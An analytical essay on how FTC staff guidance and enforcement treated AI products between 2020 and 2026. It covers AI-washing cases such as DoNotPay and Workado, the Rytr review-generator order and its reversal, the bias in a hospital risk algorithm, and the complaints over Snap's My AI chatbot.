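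After leaving the FTC, Atleson wrote in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases* (2025) that a broad claim that a tool will raise productivity may be puffery, vague praise that needs no evidence because the law does not treat it as a factual claim. A promise to raise productivity by a specific amount invites scrutiny. The distinction is sensible, but it gives sellers a reason to be vague.

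In July 2023, Atleson applied the same principle to AI detection tools in *Watching the detectives*. Companies had begun selling these tools, claiming they could identify whether a person or an AI had written a text or made an image. His main point was that sellers need evidence for their accuracy claims and should be honest about a tool's limits.

In August, Atleson wrote about ownership in *Can't lose what you never had*, another post in the FTC series. He warned companies not to mislead people about what they are buying, who made it, or what rights they have in their own work. A company that invites customers to "buy" a film may be selling only a license that it can revoke. A platform that hosts artists' work may change its terms and cut off their access. Atleson also wrote that sellers may not pass off AI-generated songs or books as the work of particular human creators.

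In the same post, Atleson applied the duty of honesty about data to what companies tell their customers, writing that a company offering generative AI "may need to" disclose whether, and to what extent, its training data includes copyrighted or otherwise protected material. He was right to hedge, because silence is deceptive only if the missing information matters to customers' choices. A parent making a birthday card probably would not care, but a design studio that sells logos probably would, since it could be liable if its logo infringes someone's rights.

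A similar condition applies to chatbots. Smith had told companies not to mislead people about whether they were dealing with one, but not that they must always disclose it. Atleson later wrote that the FTC Act requires disclosure in commercial dealings only if customers would not expect a chatbot and its presence would probably affect their choices or conduct. A Maine law passed in June 2025 has no condition about customers' choices.

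### Enforcement before and after 2025

The FTC applied this advice in Operation AI Comply, a coordinated sweep against five companies that it announced on 25 September 2024. In the agency's blog post *Operation AI Comply*, Ensor (2024) described the sweep as a continuing crackdown on "overpromises and AI-related lies," echoing Jillson's warning not to overpromise. Three of the companies, which GZERO Media identified as Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, had promised customers passive income from AI-powered online stores.

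A fourth company, DoNotPay, had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer." The FTC alleged that the product did not match the expertise of real lawyers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the product's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that it could replace any professional service. The FTC approved the case 5-0. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the Republican minority, wrote that businesses that use AI hype to cheat people "should expect a knock on the door." The commissioners split over the fifth case, against the writing tool Rytr, because it concerned what users might do with the product.

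The FTC's case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, came closest to Jillson's hiring example. In December 2024 the FTC accused the company of claiming, without adequate evidence, that its software was free of gender and racial bias. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, while the FTC put the figure at about 100,000 people. IntelliVision settled, and the order became final in January 2025. The alleged offense was an unsupported statement about bias, not bias itself, so the FTC did not need to show that the software had led to anyone's mistreatment, and it could bring the same case under its present policy against pursuing discrimination claims.

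Atleson's July 2023 advice applied almost exactly to Workado, a seller of AI-detection software. Workado advertised that its detector could tell human writing from AI writing with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, its accuracy on general, non-academic text was 53.2%. Out of 1,000 texts, the detector would misjudge 20 at the advertised rate and 468 at the rate in the complaint, compared with about 500 for a coin toss. A business that trusted the tool could easily have wrongly accused a freelance writer of using ChatGPT.

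The error arose because the product was tested on one kind of text and sold for use on another. Truth in Advertising, a consumer watchdog, quotes the FTC's allegation that Workado said its model was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays, when it was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had not built or adjusted the model, and had not checked whether it was equally accurate on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted. Atleson had warned about both problems in February 2023, when he wrote about claims that hold only under certain conditions and companies that blame an outside developer.

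The final order, which the FTC announced in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. CyberScoop reported that Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing. The FTC had filed the case under its new Republican leadership, weeks after removing Atleson's post on AI detectors from its website.

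By August 2025, Atleson had counted at least 13 FTC cases since 2023 over deceptive claims about AI or other automated tools. *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context*, published in May 2026 by DLA Piper, the law firm he had joined, counts 13 cases since 2024 of "AI washing," meaning false or exaggerated marketing claims about AI. The two counts overlap, so they cannot be added together. But the latest case in the firm's count came after Atleson's article, so the total since 2023 is at least 14.

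These cases continued under the new administration, partly because they had never divided the parties much. Atleson wrote that Ferguson had supported the four most recent cases Atleson examined, including IntelliVision and Workado. But the new leaders justified the cases differently. Mufarrige, the Bureau's director, argued in September 2025 that people will not widely adopt AI unless they can trust the market, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026). On this view, punishing false claims helps honest AI companies. That fits the administration's wish to promote AI better than Jillson's threats did, and it gives the FTC a reason to keep bringing such cases.

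In January 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with Growth Cave, which had said its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running an online course business. According to the complaint, customers had to upload their own advertisements, set their own appointments and enter the messages to send to potential buyers. The proposed orders forbid the defendants from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to make a business more profitable or efficient. The FTC had used nearly the same wording in 2025 to settle cases from Operation AI Comply.

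Four months later the agency accused CMG Media, known as Cox Media Group, and two smaller marketing firms of selling an "Active Listening" service that did not exist. The companies allegedly told small businesses that AI would pick up relevant conversations through people's smart devices, with those people's consent, and use them to target advertisements. According to the FTC, the companies had neither voice data nor consent, and were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. In 2020 Smith had warned companies against the opposite deception, collecting audio secretly.

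In August 2026 the FTC finalized orders requiring the three companies to pay a total of $930,000, which it planned to use to compensate CMG's customers. DLA Piper pointed out that without a settlement, the agency would have had only a limited ability to obtain that money.

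## What AI makers must do about foreseeable harm

An AI product can hurt people even if the company selling it describes it accurately. Between 2020 and 2023, FTC staff came to expect more of companies selling such products, including precautions against harm that customers or strangers might cause with them.

### Smith on misuse and testing

Smith raised misuse in one paragraph near the end of his post. He asked developers who sell AI to other businesses to think about how people could abuse it, and whether access controls or other technology could stop them. His example was voice-cloning software that could turn a five-second clip of someone's voice into realistic audio of them saying anything. This might help people who have lost the ability to speak, but it could also help impostors. Smith described a company that vetted its users and ran the software on its own servers instead of handing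 it over to customers, so that it could stop any abuse it learned about.

Smith cited no law that required any of this. He also only suggested outside testing, writing that companies "may want to consider" the independent tools and services becoming available. He had firmer legal support for statistical checks, because lending law encourages models that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound." A lender builds such a model by comparing creditworthy applicants with others, and periodically checks that it still predicts well. But a model can predict well and still do harm, as the hospital-care algorithm that he and Jillson both cited did.

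### How the hospital algorithm went wrong

Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients with complex conditions for extra help, such as home visits from nurses and next-day appointments. Ziad Obermeyer, one of the researchers who found the fault, explained it at PrivacyCon 2020, an FTC research conference where Jillson moderated another session, according to the FTC's conference program. The algorithm gave every patient a risk score. The few percent with the highest scores were enrolled for extra help automatically, and doctors considered many of the others.

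The developers wanted to predict who would need care, but patient records have no entry for "health needs." They had the algorithm predict costs instead, which seemed reasonable because sicker people usually cost more. In the transcript published by the FTC (2020), Obermeyer explained that Black patients were less likely to get care when they needed it, and so cost less than equally sick white patients. In an invented example, two people have equally severe diabetes. One receives $9,000 of treatment a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and receives $6,000. An algorithm that predicts both amounts perfectly will rank the second person as needing less help.

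According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), published in *Science*, correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developer, the health systems that bought the software and the people who used it had all missed the problem. The researchers contacted the developer and worked with it to make the software predict something closer to health, and the bias fell sharply.

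Jillson drew her advice about audits and openness from this case, crediting the discovery to the hospital's transparency and the researchers' independence. The case supports independent testing better than it supports publishing code. The researchers got their access through a customer, not the developer, and Obermeyer said that testing for this kind of bias doesn't require understanding the algorithm or knowing its trade secrets. A tester needs the scores and a record of how sick the patients later became. Someone reading the code could have learned that the software predicted costs, but not that this put Black patients at a disadvantage.

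Jillson also mentioned advertising research from the same conference. Muhammad Ali of Northeastern University and his colleagues bought job ads on Facebook and aimed them all at the same people, but Facebook's delivery system showed the ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was close to 90% male. Ali concluded that when a platform's algorithm decides who sees an ad, it is no longer clear who is responsible for the result. Jillson warned both those who sell biased algorithms and those who use them, but did not explain how to divide the blame between them.

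Smith had told companies to hold themselves accountable but didn't say what would happen otherwise. Jillson warned that "the FTC may do it for you." Her example was credit discrimination, including a recent case against the car dealer Bronx Honda, so the threat was strongest where ECOA already applied. She offered no protection to a company that publishes an audit with bad results, and a cautious lawyer might worry that publishing it would give the FTC evidence. She also left out Smith's advice about outsiders misusing a tool.

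### Atleson on tools that deceive

Atleson returned to the subject of misuse on the FTC blog in March 2023, after chatbots and image generators had become widely available. He wrote that Section 5 can apply to anyone who makes, sells or uses a tool that is "effectively designed to deceive," even if deception is not its intended or only purpose. He also asked developers to consider whether the foreseeable abuse was bad enough that they shouldn't offer the product at all, which went further than Smith's request that they consider how to prevent abuse.

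If AI makers decided to release a product despite foreseeable harm, the FTC's Michael Atleson expected them to take all reasonable precautions first. He thought that warning customers about misuse would hardly deter criminals, and that safeguards should be durable, built-in features that other people could not remove. He also advised sellers not to rely on detecting fakes after release, because scammers would often have moved on by then. He suggested asking whether a helpful tool needs to imitate a human.

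Taken literally, the advice about durable safeguards is a problem for any developer of a downloadable model, since users can retrain the model until its safeguards stop working. Khan's staff later published a post in favor of such models, so they presumably did not think Atleson's advice ruled them out.

Atleson's warning to advertisers about fake profiles and chatbots came from Smith; Jillson had mentioned neither. Smith's precedents were the complaints against Ashley Madison and Devumi, a company that sold fake followers and "likes." Devumi is the closer precedent for a toolmaker, because its customers used the fakes to look popular. But most generative AI has many honest uses, and it is hard to think of one for a fake follower.

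It is unclear whether a voice cloner is "effectively designed to deceive," because it is supposed to sound like a real person whether a patient or a criminal is using it. Atleson did not explain how much honest use would be enough to protect its maker.

### Atleson on chatbots that exploit trust

In May 2023, Atleson turned in *The Luring Test* to harm that a chatbot might do to its own users. He gave two reasons people might trust a chatbot too much. The first is "automation bias," the tendency to trust a machine's answers too much because machines seem neutral. The second is anthropomorphism, or treating a thing as if it were human, which adds to that trust when a company has its chatbot use emojis and call itself "I." People may come to believe that the chatbot understands them and is on their side.

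Atleson worried that companies would use users' trust, deliberately or not, to steer them into harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing or jobs. He singled out advertising, writing that a chatbot's output should clearly separate paid content from the rest and that people should know when a commercial relationship is behind a recommendation.

Suppose a budgeting chatbot recommends a one-year, $3,000 loan at 30% interest to someone who could get 12% elsewhere, because the lender pays the chatbot's owner a commission. If the customer repays everything at the end of the year, the bad advice costs them $540. If this happened to many people, the FTC could probably show substantial injury easily under the unfairness test. The company might argue that customers could have compared rates, but that argument is weaker if the chatbot presented itself as a friend and hid the commission.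 Atleson did not say how far the law excuses people for trusting a machine too much. The FTC might find it easier to allege deception over the hidden commission.

Jillson had applied the same test to an advertising model that considered race and sex. Atleson wrote that a practice can be unlawful even if it doesn't harm every customer, and even if the people it harms are not a group protected by antidiscrimination law. Nahra, Evers and colleagues, in *FTC Warns Companies about Generative AI*, considered this significant. Atleson's reading extended Jillson's reasoning to many more people, but it was also the more conventional reading of the statute, which concerns injury to consumers and doesn't mention protected groups. As in the Rite Aid case, the FTC could act for the borrower in the example without treating Section 5 as a civil rights law.

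Atleson also wrote that it was perhaps not the best time to fire people who work on AI ethics. If the FTC came to investigate, he wrote, such cuts "might not be a good look." His point was that a company that has dismissed the people who assess its risks will find it harder to show that it assessed them properly, not that the law requires an ethics team. He advised companies to plan for foreseeable "downstream uses" of a tool, train staff and contractors, and monitor what happens after release.

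### Rytr

The FTC tested much of this thinking in September 2024 in its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with 43 functions, including one that produced testimonials and reviews. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, a user only had to enter a few words and choose a tone. When someone typed "this product" and "dog shampoo," the tool wrote that the reviewer's dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat, though the user had mentioned neither.

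Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. The FTC found that 24 of them had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 reviews for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, more than 1,200 a day.

The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. This theory comes from a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that labeled clothing as wool when it was not. The Court held the manufacturer responsible for misleading shoppers, even though the shops that sold the clothing knew the truth. The FTC also alleged that Rytr's review service was unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews that shoppers could not recognize. In the FTC's view, the service had little or no legitimate use, so it had no benefits to weigh against the harm.

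Consumer Reports (2024) supported the settlement, calling the injury to consumers foreseeable. Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed that the tool did not require users to enter anything about their experience with a product. Kelley Drye wrote in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* that the case was novel because it held a company directly liable for a third party's potential misuse, not because it involved AI.

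Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, dissented. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson argued that the tool could produce honest reviews as well as false ones, as could pencils, printers and word processors. He noted that the Supreme Court had refused to hold the maker of Betamax video recorders liable for copyright infringement, because people could also use the machines lawfully. In his view, the seller of such a product is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. He also thought it was too early for the FTC to regulate AI aggressively, and that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write threatened free speech.

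Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on the unfairness claim. She argued that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the reviews, and that it had ignored the benefits of a drafting aid. For example, a dog owner who read the shampoo draft might remember that her pet was shedding more, and write a more useful review. Holyoak objected to banning useful products because people might misuse them.

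The comparison with pencils is weak because the tool, unlike a pencil, made up facts, such as details about a dog's coat. The FTC also did not have to prove that the harm had already happened, since the unfairness test includes practices that are "likely" to cause it. It is hard to imagine an honest reason to draft 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month. But the dissenters were right that the FTC had not shown what happened to the reviews, or that the tool was useless to ordinary customers. Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use. Limiting the number of reviews, or requiring users to describe their own experience, would have addressed the worst abuse while leaving a drafting aid available.

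The majority chose to ban Rytr from offering any service dedicated to, or promoted as, generating reviews. The FTC approved the final order 3-2 in December 2024. In letters to critics, the FTC said the case was "narrowly focused" and did not make every review generator illegal. It also rejected consumer groups' proposals for broader duties, such as making Rytr restrict requests clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk. In October, a week after the FTC announced the case, Alston & Bird's *The FTC Takes Aim at Deceptive AI Claims* (2024) had advised companies to limit how customers could use a neutral tool if some uses might mislead the public.

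The Rytr order lasted about a year. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, try to change or cancel those that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes as its first action under the plan. Ferguson was chair by then, and Rytr consented. The commissioners decided that the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier may be liable for providing the means to deceive.

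| What the supplier does | Earlier example | Why the commissioners thought Rytr was different |
|---|---|---|
| Gives sellers misleading marketing material to pass on | A manufacturer's deceptive list prices | Rytr had not written any such material itself |
| Provides something inherently deceptive | Punch boards for illegal lotteries | The tool could also draft honest reviews |
| Knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will break the law with the product | A clockmaker that knew a licensee was using its trademark to mislead buyers | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or that anyone had published the reviews |

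The commissioners wrote that the complaint acknowledged a legitimate use, creating an editable first draft. That reading is generous, because the paragraph they cited says only that the tool produced genuine-sounding reviews quickly and easily, and the complaint later denies that the service had any real legitimate use. Their point about knowledge is stronger. Rytr's records showed the enormous volumes of reviews, which might have given it reason to suspect fraud, but the FTC had never made that argument.

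This reasoning limits how far Atleson's advice about foreseeable misuse applies. Almost any maker of a voice cloner can foresee that someone will use it for fraud. Under the 2025 order, that general awareness is not enough for liability if the product also has honest uses. A company could still be liable if it learns that a particular customer is running a scam and keeps serving that customer.

### Snap's chatbot

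Ferguson also opposed a case about a chatbot's effects on its users. On 16 January 2025, four days before he became chair, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. The complaint alleged that My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, posed "risks and harms" to young users. The FTC does not usually make such referrals public, as it acknowledged in its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025). All three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025).

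In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson called the meeting that approved the complaint "farcical" and did not take part. He wrote that the complaint misread Section 5 and directly conflicted with the First Amendment, and he promised a fuller explanation if the Justice Department filed it. As of July 2026, neither the FTC nor the Justice Department had published the complaint.

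Moriarty finds it hard to reconcile that dissent with the FTC's July 2026 proposal, which treats secretly steering a chatbot away from accuracy as possible deception. Utah, Texas and Arkansas allege that Snap promised My AI was safe for young people even though it gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from parents. Moriarty argues that if the FTC's complaint was similar, Ferguson seems more eager to act against chatbots with progressive views than against those that harm children.

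The criticism is fair if the federal complaint also rested on broken promises. It is less convincing if the FTC argued that the chatbot's design was unfair regardless of what Snap had said about it, because the 2026 proposal concerns only what companies lead users to expect. Moriarty acknowledges there may be an explanation. Ferguson could settle the question by publishing his objections in detail.

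West Virginia sued Snap on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state alleges that Snap released My AI to all users, including minors, on 19 April 2023 after only brief testing. A month earlier, Atleson had urged companies to take precautions before a launch and had mentioned children and teenagers among the people at risk. Snap had first offered the chatbot to paying subscribers, thousands of them teenagers, and allegedly described this as a way to "test new features at scale." The state has not yet proved its claims.

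The FTC is again examining the risks of AI products. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that the agency had sent the two companies subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding marketing materials and internal documents. The marketing materials could support a deception case, and the internal documents might show whether the companies had foreseen the harm and what they did about it, which Atleson had told companies to be ready to explain.
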